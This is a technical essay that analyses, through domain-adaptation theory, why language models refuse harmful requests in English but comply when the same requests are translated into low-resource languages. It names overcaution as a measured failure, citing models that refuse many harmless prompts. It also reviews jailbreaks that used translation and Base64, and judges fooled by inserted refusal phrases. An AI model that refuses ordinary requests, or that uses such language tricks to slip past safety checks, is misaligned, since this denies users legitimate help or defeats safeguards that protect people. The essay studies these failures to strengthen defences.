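# Cross-lingual safety failure as domain shift: what generalization bounds can say about refusal in underrepresented languages

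## Refusal in other languages stated as a learning problem

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text in many languages, some of which make up very little of the data. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Most of this safety training is in English, so a model may refuse a request in English but answer the same request translated into Zulu.

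Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning theory that studies classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. Its best-known results bound the error on the new data by the error on the old data plus a distance between the two kinds of data. Refusal across languages looks like a case of this. The source language is the one used for most safety training, usually English, and the target language is the one in which someone uses the model.

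*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 answered under 1% of harmful requests in English, but 79% when an attacker could try several languages with little training text. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced unsafe answers about three times as often in such languages as in languages with plentiful training text. The pattern is no longer uniform. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations failed most often in English.

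These studies group languages into high, medium and low resource tiers by how much training text exists, but they define the tiers differently. Deng and colleagues use a language's share of CommonCrawl, a large public scrape of the web. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium, and the rest are low, which makes Bengali low and Arabic medium. Yong and colleagues use another classification, in which Bengali is medium and Arabic high. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) objects that only Yoruba, of the 14 languages in one well-known refusal dataset, is low-resource by standard criteria, while Polish and Thai, which were also used as examples of the lower tiers, have far more language technology. Claims about "low-resource languages" in different papers may therefore be based on very different languages.

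### Prompts, labels and errors

Let x be a prompt, and let the label y be 1 if the model should refuse it and 0 if the model should answer. The classifier h describes what the model actually does, with h(x) = 1 when it refuses and h(x) = 0 when it answers. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) defines a domain as a distribution D over inputs together with a labelling function f that gives the right label for each input. Its running example is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user, who gets different mail but mostly agrees about what counts as spam. Here the source domain (D_S, f_S) consists of English prompts and the right decisions about them, and the target domain (D_T, f_T) consists of prompts in another language, such as Swahili, and the right decisions about those.

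The source error is the average disagreement between the model and the right label over source prompts, and the target error is the same thing over target prompts:

ε_S(h) = E over x from D_S of |h(x) − f_S(x)|

ε_T(h) = E over x from D_T of |h(x) − f_T(x)|

For refusal, this error is the share of prompts on which the model answers when it should refuse or refuses when it should answer. The two mistakes harm different people, and it pays to separate them. Write π_T for the share of target prompts that are harmful, m_T for the share of harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse, and o_T for the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Then

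ε_T(h) = π_T · m_T + (1 − π_T) · o_T

Safety papers estimate m_T with the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe answer (Zhang and colleagues call it the jailbreak success rate). The quantity o_T is over-refusal, which *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) and many other papers measure with XSTest, a set that includes hard negatives (harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones).

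When harmful prompts are rare, total error is a poor measure of how many of them a model misses. Suppose 6% of prompts are harmful, and a model misses half of them while refusing 2% of the harmless ones. Its refusal error is 4.9%, not much lower than the 6% error of a model that never refuses anything. Any bound on total error has this weakness, because the formula only gives m_T ≤ ε_T / π_T. In this example, a model guaranteed to have a total error below 5% could still miss 83% of the harmful prompts.

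The rate at which a model complies with harmful prompts cannot be used as a proxy for the rate at which it refuses harmless ones, or the reverse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model tuned to refuse harmful political prompts. Its rate of unsafe behaviour on broader benchmarks fell from 0.2626 to 0.0014, but at the same checkpoint its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 0.02 to 0.74, so much of the apparent safety may have been indiscriminate refusal. Across models, the two rates seem almost unrelated. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored under 1% on both.

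### What changes between two languages

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between domains, so p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), but the right answer for each input stays the same, so p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x). For example, a request for bomb-making instructions in Amharic is written in a different script from the same request in English, but the model should refuse both.

Under label shift, also called prior shift, the share of harmful prompts differs between domains, p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), but the distribution of prompts within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same. Suppose attackers learn that Zulu prompts get past a model's safeguards and start translating their requests into Zulu. The harmful share of Zulu traffic rises, even though Zulu speakers' own requests have not changed.

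Conditional shift is a change in the relation between features and right answers, so that p_S(y | x) ≠ p_T(y | x). For example, a word may be a slur in one culture and an ordinary noun in another. Research on hate speech has many such cases. The Indonesian annotators of *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, reported that certain insults do not translate, and that templates about government carried a different sentiment depending on the group they targeted. *Multi3Hate* (2024) lists reasons why annotators from different cultures disagree about the same content, including that a minority in one country can be the majority in another. Definitions of hate speech also depend on culture, according to *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024).

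Some of the difficulty exists within a single language. Whether a slur does harm often depends on who is speaking, as *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) points out for slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. A prompt may not reveal who wrote it. Ben-David and colleagues allow for this by letting f(x) take values between 0 and 1. How much conditional shift matters for refusal probably depends on the kind of harm, because cultures disagree more about insults, religion and sex than about nerve gas.

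Kouw and Loog (2018) explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that pure covariate shift and pure label shift can be corrected without fully labelled data from both domains, but correcting conditional shift requires labelled target data. For refusal, getting those labels means asking people who know the target culture which prompts a model should refuse.

A further condition, overlap, holds when every input that can occur in the target domain can also occur in the source domain. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) uses a version that requires the source density to be at least some fixed positive number at every point the target domain can produce. Given overlap and covariate shift, one can estimate target error from source data by weighting each source example by p_T(x) / p_S(x), which is undefined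 where the source density is zero. The tightest computable bound in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) also requires overlap.

Hardly any string of characters occurs as both an English and an Amharic prompt. Covariate shift therefore holds almost automatically, because hardly any string could have different labels in the two domains, but this gives little help in choosing a rule that works in Amharic. Johansson and colleagues point out that if two rules both fit the source data and disagree on target inputs, the source data cannot determine which is right. For example, "refuse requests for help with explosives" and "refuse prompts that contain English words for explosives" might do equally well on an English training set, but the second rule never refuses Amharic prompts.

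Transfer has to depend on the model's internal encoding, which may place an Amharic prompt close to its English counterpart. The assumptions then have to hold for the encodings, but Johansson and colleagues show that covariate shift can fail for encodings even when it holds for the inputs. An encoding that discards information can merge inputs that need different answers, such as the slur and the ordinary noun.

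### Translated benchmarks and real traffic

Most evidence on cross-lingual refusal comes from translated benchmarks. MultiJail, a dataset by Deng and colleagues, contains 315 harmful English prompts and native speakers' translations of them into nine other languages. Every prompt is harmful, so π equals 1 in all ten languages and label shift is impossible. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of language, because a higher attack success rate in Swahili cannot come from more harmful requests. The drawback is that a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score.

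Most real chatbot traffic is harmless, and the harmful share varies by dataset and platform. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations from a free chatbot service, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of the user turns. The same tool flagged 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier collection of real conversations, and almost nothing in instruction datasets written by experts or models. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.9% overall for conversations that users chose to share publicly, ranging from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok.

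These are only rough stand-ins for π. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the flagged user turns in WildChat, and a flagged turn is not necessarily one a model should refuse. A second detector, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of the same turns, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. The figures also combine languages. Calculating them separately for each language would require a detector that works equally well in all of them, and Yan and colleagues had to exclude the languages Detoxify does not support from their analysis with that tool. Label shift between English and a low-resource language is therefore hard to measure, for much the same reason that refusal in that language is hard to get right.

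Translation also affects which prompts represent the target domain. SEAHateCheck's Indonesian annotators found that unnatural-sounding test sentences were often word-for-word translations from English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) addresses this problem with a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili that pairs each literal translation with a culturally localized prompt. A model's error on translated English is its error on one particular D_T, which may be some distance from the one that native speakers generate.

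### Mismatched generalization

Safety researchers had an informal account of this before anyone ran the multilingual tests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways. One is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The other is mismatched generalization, where the model can handle some kind of input but what it learned about refusing does not carry over to it. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse dataset than safety training does, so the model gains abilities that its safety training did not cover.

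Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests written in Base64, but GPT-4 could, and it answered some harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues list translation into other languages as a related trick. They argue that scale alone will not help, because a larger model gains more such abilities that safety training has to cover. Yong and colleagues adopted the term for their own result. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) later recast the idea in terms of the domains that a model's training covers.

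In domain adaptation terms, the prompts people send overlap with the pretraining data but not with the safety data. This suggests that attack success should be highest where the model understands the language well enough to help but has seen few refusals in it, and lower where it understands the language too poorly to help. The 2023 results fit this pattern. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the prompts in Zulu but only 16% in Guarani, where two thirds of its responses were neither a refusal nor a usable answer. Distance from English alone would not produce the drop from Zulu to Guarani.

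The informal account is hard to falsify because almost any failure on an unusual prompt can count as mismatched generalization after the fact. The formal version has terms that researchers can measure in advance. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the distance between two domains by training a classifier to tell their unlabelled examples apart. The better the classifier performs, the larger the estimated distance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a similar test to safety data, using a simple classifier to try to distinguish training prompts from evaluation prompts. On two halves of the training set, the classifier scored 0.503, where 0.5 is chance, which gives a baseline for "no shift". The paper also reports that harm categories with less than 5% of the training data drew harmful responses more often than better-covered ones, 29.7% against 16.5% in one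 comparison and 7.5% against 4.4% in another.

Testing whether a classifier can tell two domains apart is useless for measuring the distance between languages, because any classifier can tell Amharic from English. The distance has to include only differences that could matter for refusal, and the bounds are meant to restrict it in this way. Their assumptions are also explicit. Ben-David and colleagues allow the labelling rule to differ between domains, but they need some single classifier to do well in both, and one can at least ask whether that is true of English and Hausa.

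### Where the fit is loose

A chat model writes text rather than outputting a 0 or a 1, and a person or another model decides whether the text amounts to a refusal, so the h that researchers measure is the model and the judge together. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade answers on a six-point scale, then split the scale into safe and unsafe. The judge agreed with human annotators on 93% to 97% of these binary decisions, though outside Chinese, Thai and Bengali the annotators worked from machine translation.

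A judge can mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one because it contains the wording of a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" at the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. For 38% of the harmful answers, at least one of three such sentences flipped the verdict of WildGuard-7B, a model built to detect unsafe content, from harmful to harmless. If a judge's error rate varies with language, part of the measured gap between source and target error comes from the judge.

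Some responses fit neither label. Yong and colleagues needed a third category, "unclear", for answers that were nonsense or merely translated the prompt. It covered 30% of the Zulu responses and 67% of the Hmong ones. Counting these as safe would treat poor language ability as safety. The problem is smaller for recent models, at least in the languages of MultiJail, where Zhang and colleagues found only 0.7% of responses invalid or missing. They also sampled ten answers per prompt, because a model may refuse on one run and comply on the next. In the formal setting, h(x) then becomes a probability of refusal, which the definition of error can accommodate.

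Agents that use tools are harder to treat as the theory's classifier because they make more than one decision. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) finds that the language of a request affects both whether a model calls a tool to act on a harmful instruction and how harmful its output is afterwards. These two effects can work against each other. For models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the overall yield of harm was higher in Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole than in English, even though the output after a tool call was less harmful, because more harmful requests reached the tool. Guard models, which screen prompts and answers and return a verdict, match the theory's classifier much better. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) observes that they also depend on recognising harm in the language of the input. Their multilingual training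 data relies heavily on machine translation from English.

Pretraining is the most awkward mismatch with the textbook setting, in which a learner has labelled source data, perhaps some unlabelled target data, and a known split between them. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of target-language text before safety training starts, and that text has shaped the encoding on which refusal depends. For closed models, outsiders do not know how much of this text there was, or whether the safety data included some refusals in Bengali or Swahili. If it included some in Bengali, then Bengali is a thinly sampled part of the source domain, and a bound computed from English alone does not describe the actual training run.

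## Upper bounds on error in a new language

The bound that most later work builds on comes from Ben-David and colleagues. It holds for every classifier h in a chosen class H:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ*

For refusal, H might contain every linear classifier on a model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers the model computes for a prompt at a given layer. h can be any member of H, however it was chosen.

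The middle term uses the HΔH-divergence:

d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of |P_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − P_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

Here "sup" means, roughly, the largest value. Two refusal rules may disagree more often on prompts in one language than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the English and Swahili disagreement rates for any two rules in H. It doesn't depend on labels, so unlabelled prompts in both languages are enough to estimate it.

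The last term is the joint optimal error:

λ* = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

We call the classifier that reaches this minimum h*. If λ* is large, any classifier in H that does well in English does badly in the other language.

The proof is short. Let ε_T(h, h′) be the share of target prompts on which h and h′ disagree, and define ε_S(h, h′) in the same way for source prompts. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

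≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH

≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH

= ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ*

The first line is a triangle inequality, because h can be wrong about a prompt only if h* is also wrong about it or the two disagree. The second line moves from target to source prompts. This changes the rate at which h and h* disagree by at most half the divergence, a bound that holds for every pair in H, including (h, h*). The third line applies the triangle inequality again, on source prompts.

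A richer class H is more likely to contain a rule that works in both languages, which lowers λ*, but it also contains more pairs of rules that disagree at different rates in the two languages, which raises the divergence.

### Conventions and sample sizes

Papers differ by a factor of two in how they write the divergence term. Ben-David and colleagues put a 2 in the definition of the divergence and a ½ in the bound, so the term runs from 0 to 1, like an error rate. An earlier version of the theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, has the 2 but not the ½. It also measures the distance with single classifiers from H, but its proof compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain, and a distance based on single classifiers does not generally bound that difference. The later version fixes this by using pairs of classifiers.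 Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, drop the 2 from the definition but keep the ½ when they restate the older bound. Taken literally, this halves the divergence term, which the proof does not justify.

With a finite number of unlabelled prompts, m′ from each language, the bound needs an extra term. It then holds with probability at least 1 − δ if one adds

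4 · √[(2v · log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′]

where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on a hidden state with 2,048 entries, v is 2,049. At δ = 0.05, a million prompts from each language would still leave this term at about 0.98. For simple thresholds on a single score, v is 1, and 100,000 prompts bring the term down to 0.07. With 315 prompts per language, which is the size of MultiJail, it is 0.92 even for thresholds. Translated safety benchmarks are therefore far too small to certify anything in this way, whatever the true divergence. (The source error also needs estimating from labelled English prompts, which adds a similar term.)

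Ben-David and colleagues also consider training sets that include some labelled target data, as a safety dataset with a few Bengali refusals would. Suppose training gives weight α to target error and 1 − α to source error. The gap between this weighted error and the target error is at most (1 − α) times the sum of the divergence term and λ*. Past a certain number of target examples, it is better to ignore the source data. They calculate this threshold as 3,130 examples for one setting modelled on their experiments with Amazon reviews, where v was 1,601. The threshold is roughly v divided by the square of the total distance between domains, so a simple rule reaches it with far fewer target examples than a complicated one.

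### The distance between labelling rules

λ* is awkward because it depends on H and mixes errors from both domains. Theorem 4.1 of Zhao and colleagues replaces it with a direct comparison of the two labelling functions:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_H̃(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

E_S and E_T are averages over source and target prompts. For classifiers that output only 0 or 1, d_H̃ equals ½ d_HΔH. In the last term, E_S|f_S − f_T| is the error from applying the target culture's standard for refusal to English prompts. If both cultures agree on which prompts about nerve gas to refuse, those prompts add nothing to the term. The last term does not depend on H, and it is zero under covariate shift.

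The proof again uses the triangle inequality, but with a labelling function in place of h*:

ε_T(h) = ε_T(h, f_T) ≤ ε_S(h, f_T) + d_H̃ ≤ ε_S(h) + E_S|f_S − f_T| + d_H̃

Going through f_S instead gives the version with E_T. The step from target to source applies the divergence to the pair (h, f_T), which is valid only if f_T belongs to H. The version with E_T needs f_S in H for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for any class, and in that form it is false. Let H contain just two rules, "always answer" and "always refuse". Suppose every source prompt is harmless, every target prompt is harmful, and both languages have the same labelling function. The difference between labelling functions is then zero. The divergence is also zero, because two constant rules agree either on every prompt or on none. "Always answer" has a source error of 0, so the theorem bounds its target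 error at 0, but its actual target error is 1. The older bound still holds in this case because λ* is 1.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a version with the same last term that needs no such condition, but it measures distance over every possible event instead of only those that H can pick out. English and Amharic share hardly any strings, so on raw text that distance is nearly at its maximum and the bound is vacuous. Using the smaller divergence requires the condition on the labelling functions, which is a serious restriction for refusal because nobody expects a linear rule to capture exactly what a model should refuse.

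Both theorems still require target labels. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ* accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they assume λ* is negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. For refusal, that assumption would be risky wherever cultures disagree about what is harmful.

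### Measuring the divergence with a classifier

If a classifier trained to tell the two domains apart makes the wrong call on a share err of an equal mix of source and target examples, the usual estimate of the divergence is

2 · (1 − 2 · err)

This is the proxy A-distance, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes. If the classifier were the best one in H, the formula would give the exact H-divergence of the samples. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, so researchers train one with an ordinary loss function and use its error.

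A valid bound requires a number at least as large as the true divergence, but the proxy is at most that large. The trained domain classifier may be worse than the best one, so the proxy can only understate the H-divergence. For the linear classifiers that Ben-David and colleagues used, the H-divergence is itself no larger than the HΔH-divergence. A high proxy distance is therefore informative, but a low one may only mean that the domain classifier was poor.

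*Analysis of Representations* reports the proxy distance for part-of-speech tagging, with training text from the *Wall Street Journal* and test text from biomedical abstracts. With the original word features, the distance was 1.796 and the error on biomedical text was 25.3%. A method that learned shared features from unlabelled text reduced the distance to 0.211 and the error to 21.6%. Random projections of the features reduced the distance almost as much, to 0.223, but raised the error to 56.1% because they destroyed information needed for the task. A small divergence is therefore of little use unless source error is also small. Even then, counterexamples to learning invariant representations show that low target error isn't guaranteed.

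### Why the class of classifiers decides the result

Suppose H contains all linear classifiers on a hidden state, including the constant rule "always answer". When any classifier h in H is paired with "always answer", the two disagree exactly where h refuses. So if a linear classifier can distinguish English from Swahili with 1% error, the divergence term is at least 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98, and the bound exceeds 1 if the source error is above 2%.

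The reason is that "refuse everything in Swahili and answer everything in English" is itself a linear rule. No developer would want it, but the theorem covers every pair of rules in H. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) uses two mixed clouds of points to show that the distance between domains depends on the class of rules. A linear classifier failed to separate the clouds and a nonlinear one separated them fairly well, so the two domains were close for the linear class and far apart for the nonlinear class.

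How well can linear classifiers read language from hidden states? Very well, in every model that researchers have checked:

- *CLaS-Bench* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 32 languages, including Swahili. Accuracy was above 99% from layer 14 onward. Each probe separated one language from a balanced mixture of the others, not from English alone.
- Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, tested six models on English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. Their results table gives average accuracies between 85.5% and 96.2%, depending on the model, where chance is 20%. (The 99.8% average in their introduction does not match the table.)
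- Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tried about 200 languages at once on the small model Llama 3.2 1B. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. Hindi was among the harder cases, at about 0.76, because the classifier confused it with other languages in the same script.

The multi-way results do not directly give a divergence between two languages, but mistakes such as those on Hindi suggest that much of the remaining error comes from confusing closely related languages, which English and Swahili are not.

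Hidden states from different languages can be told apart even when the sentences have the same content, so translating a benchmark doesn't remove the difference. Martins and Dunn tested this with translations of the same sentences from the European Parliament. At the layers they report in detail, at least 98% of the Portuguese and Spanish sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the average for another.

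Translations can have similar hidden states in a language model even when a classifier can still tell the languages apart. Many researchers describe the middle layers as shared between languages because of this similarity. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi et al., 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.922 between translations in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, against 0.375 in the last layer. Yet how separable the languages are in that middle layer depends on the classifier: a linear probe identified the language with an F1 score of about 92 out of 100, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each sentence by the most similar ones, scored 55.

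Two languages can be easy to tell apart and still have zero divergence over a class of classifiers H. Suppose every Swahili hidden state equals the hidden state of its English translation plus a fixed vector w. If w is large compared with the spread of the data, a linear classifier separates the languages perfectly. Now let u be a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and call the projection of a hidden state on u its harmfulness score. If w is perpendicular to u, the scores have the same distribution in both languages, so the divergence is zero when H contains only thresholds on that score.

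*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) gives some reason to take this picture seriously. In two small models, adding a multiple of a single direction to the hidden state could switch the language of the output. In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused a harmful request in Spanish before the intervention and in English after it. We would expect this if the language direction did not affect the decision to refuse. But this is one example in a high-resource language, and Srivastav's conclusion that language can change without disturbing a model's "safety state" needs much more support.

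Shrinking H narrows what the bound covers, because the theorem applies only to classifiers in H. A bound for thresholds on a harmfulness score therefore applies to a chat model only if the model refuses exactly when the score passes a threshold. If the model's decision differs from the threshold rule on a share r of target prompts, the bound on its error increases by r. Estimating r requires running the model on target prompts, but it doesn't require labels.

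### A worked example

Suppose half of the prompts in each language are harmful, and that harmfulness scores within each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 in both languages. Harmful prompts have a mean of 3.17 in the source language but only 1.85 in the target language, and the model refuses when the score is above 2. These numbers are illustrative, but they were inspired by a shift measured in real models.

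Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and let H contain every threshold on the score, including "always refuse" and "always answer".

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts missed, source | Φ(2 − 3.17) | 0.121 |
| Harmful prompts missed, target | Φ(2 − 1.85) | 0.560 |
| Harmless prompts refused, both languages | 1 − Φ(2) | 0.023 |
| Source error | ½ (0.121 + 0.023) | 0.072 |
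| True target error | ½ (0.560 + 0.023) | 0.291 |
| Divergence term | ½ [Φ(0.66) − Φ(−0.66)] | 0.245 |
| λ*, at a threshold of 1.21 | 0.069 + 0.187 | 0.256 |
| Bound on target error | 0.072 + 0.245 + 0.256 | 0.573 |

The model refuses 88% of harmful prompts in the source language and 44% in the target language. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the scores between them, so the divergence term depends on the range of scores whose probability differs most between the languages. Harmless prompts contribute equally in both languages and cancel out. The two distributions of harmful-prompt scores cross at 2.51, halfway between their means, and the range that differs most is everything below that point.

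The bound of 0.57 is below 1, so it is not strictly vacuous, but it is about twice the true error of 0.29 and higher than the 0.5 error of a coin toss. If the bound had to cover all linear classifiers on a hidden state from which the language can be predicted with 99% accuracy, it would be at least 0.072 + 0.98 = 1.05, even with λ* at zero.

About half of the excess comes from the second line of the proof. The model's rule and the best joint rule disagree on 9% of source prompts and 19% of target prompts, a change of 0.10, but the theorem uses the largest change for any pair of thresholds, which is 0.245. The rest comes from the two triangle inequalities, which count some mistakes twice.

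The bound is even weaker for the miss rate on harmful prompts, which safety researchers care about most. Total error limits the miss rate only through m_T ≤ ε_T / π_T. If half the prompts are harmful, a total error of up to 0.573 allows a miss rate of up to 1.15, which rules nothing out because a miss rate can't exceed 1.

The theorem gives a much tighter bound when applied to harmful prompts alone. A model that always refuses then makes no errors in either language, so λ* is zero. The source error is the source miss rate of 0.121, and the divergence term between the two harmful distributions is 0.491. Their sum bounds the target miss rate at 0.61, not far above the true 0.56. However, this requires a sample of target-language prompts known to be harmful, and anyone who has one can measure the miss rate directly by running the model on it and counting the unsafe answers.

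Zhao and colleagues' approach also gives a tighter bound, about 0.42. Here the probability that a prompt with a given score is harmful serves as the labelling function. Averaged over source prompts, this probability differs between the languages by about 0.10. The proof requires the class to include the target language's probability curve, but adding it leaves the divergence term at 0.245, because every set the curve contributes is still a range of scores. The improvement depends on knowing how labels relate to scores in the target language, which is most of what we are trying to find out.

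### Other distances between languages

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Ben-David and colleagues use twice this distance in the version of the bound that needs no condition on the labelling functions. They note that no finite sample can estimate it accurately for arbitrary distributions. In the worked example, the total variation between the score distributions is 0.245, the same as the divergence term. Considering only thresholds therefore doesn't reduce the distance once the hidden state has been reduced to a score. All of the reduction comes from discarding the rest of the hidden state, from which the language is easy to identify.

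The discrepancy distance generalises the HΔH-divergence to other losses. It compares two rules' average loss relative to each other across the two languages, rather than how often they disagree. For a loss that counts disagreements, it equals ½ d_HΔH. It would suit a model whose answers a judge grades on a scale of harm rather than as safe or unsafe. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it when H is not too complex, but the estimate still requires a search over pairs of rules. Redko and colleagues list bounds that use it for both classification and regression, starting with one by Mansour and others in 2009.

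Maximum mean discrepancy avoids that search. It compares the average value of a function in the two domains and takes the largest difference over a family of smooth functions defined by a similarity measure called a kernel. The estimate needs only the similarity of every pair of examples, so computation grows with the square of the sample size, and its sampling error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension of the hidden state. Redko and colleagues list a bound that adds the discrepancy to the source error. Such bounds assume that the loss belongs to the family of smooth functions, so choosing a kernel amounts to choosing H. A general-purpose kernel on the full hidden state will detect the difference in language.

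The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 0.66, since half of the prompts have scores that are 1.32 lower in the target language. Unlike total variation, it can be small even when two distributions have no point in common. Computing it exactly requires finding the best matching between two samples, and the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows very quickly with dimension. Several of the bounds in Redko and colleagues' survey use this distance. They typically multiply it by a limit on how sharply a classifier's output can change, so they suit a model whose probability of refusal rises gradually with the score but don't apply to a hard threshold. On full hidden states, the distance can again include differences unrelated to refusal. If Swahili hidden states are English ones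 shifted by a fixed vector w, the Wasserstein distance is the length of w, whether or not w has anything to do with refusal.

Using a different distance does not remove the need for target labels. In Redko and colleagues' summary, most bounds that add a distance to the source error also contain a term, much like λ*, that nobody can estimate from unlabelled data.

The f-divergences and Rényi divergences are computed from the ratio of the two probability densities. An f-divergence averages a convex function of this ratio. The family includes total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the χ² divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. One of the bounds in the survey uses χ², and Zhao and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon for a lower bound on error. Estimating these divergences usually means estimating the density ratio, which is hard in high dimensions. When the two distributions don't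 overlap, total variation and Jensen–Shannon are at their maximum, while Kullback–Leibler and χ² can be infinite, so none of them would be useful on raw text in two scripts.

Rényi divergences average a power of the ratio, and they lead to bounds that multiply the source error instead of adding to it. The limiting case is the easiest to follow. If no input is more than k times as common in the target domain as in the source, and the right answers are the same in both, then

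ε_T(h) ≤ k · ε_S(h)

This bound is attractive because it has no λ* and because a very small source error makes the target error small too. But it requires covariate shift, which fails for the scores in the worked example. A prompt with a score of 1.25 has a 26% chance of being harmful in the source language and a 65% chance in the target language. No score is more than about 2.2 times as common in the target language as in the source language, so someone who assumed covariate shift would conclude that the target error is at most 2.2 × 0.072, or 16%, when it is actually 29%.

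## Why matching representations across languages is not enough

One way to train a model, based on the upper bounds, is to reduce the source error and the divergence by changing the encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into a hidden state. The developer can measure both of these quantities, but can't measure λ* without target labels. If English and Swahili prompts produced exactly the same distribution of hidden states, the divergence would be zero for every class of classifiers. Even then, a model that refuses correctly in English could fail to do so in Swahili, because λ* could still be large.

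Domain-adversarial training aims to build such an encoder by training three networks together. The encoder g turns a prompt x into a representation z = g(x), a task classifier h predicts from z whether to refuse, and a discriminator predicts from z which language the prompt was in. The task classifier learns from labelled English prompts, while the discriminator needs prompts in both languages but no refusal labels. DANN, the best-known version, reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the languages harder to tell apart. On this view, training has succeeded when English error is low and the discriminator does no better than chance.

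The method remains popular for multilingual models. *UniBERT* (2025) combined it with masked language modelling and distillation, and reported a statistically significant gain (p = 0.018) over models trained on single languages. UniBERT was also trained on data in more languages than those models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. *MGhana-ST* (2026) used the method in speech translation for Ga, Twi, Ewe and Fante, but did not check whether the encoder became less language-specific.

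### A counterexample with perfect alignment

An encoder that maps every prompt to the same point aligns the languages perfectly but is useless. Zhao and colleagues mention this case, but domain-adversarial training would avoid it because its source error is high. Their main counterexample has both perfect alignment and zero source error.

Each input in the example is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 3/2. If we read label 1 as "refuse", the rule "refuse everything between −½ and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either domain.

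Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But the source prompts to refuse now lie above ½, and the target prompts to refuse lie below it. At every point, the right answer in one domain is the wrong answer in the other, so every classifier h satisfies

ε_S(h∘g) + ε_T(h∘g) = 1

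A classifier that is perfect on the source misclassifies every target prompt. The upper bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, but λ* has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound is vacuous.

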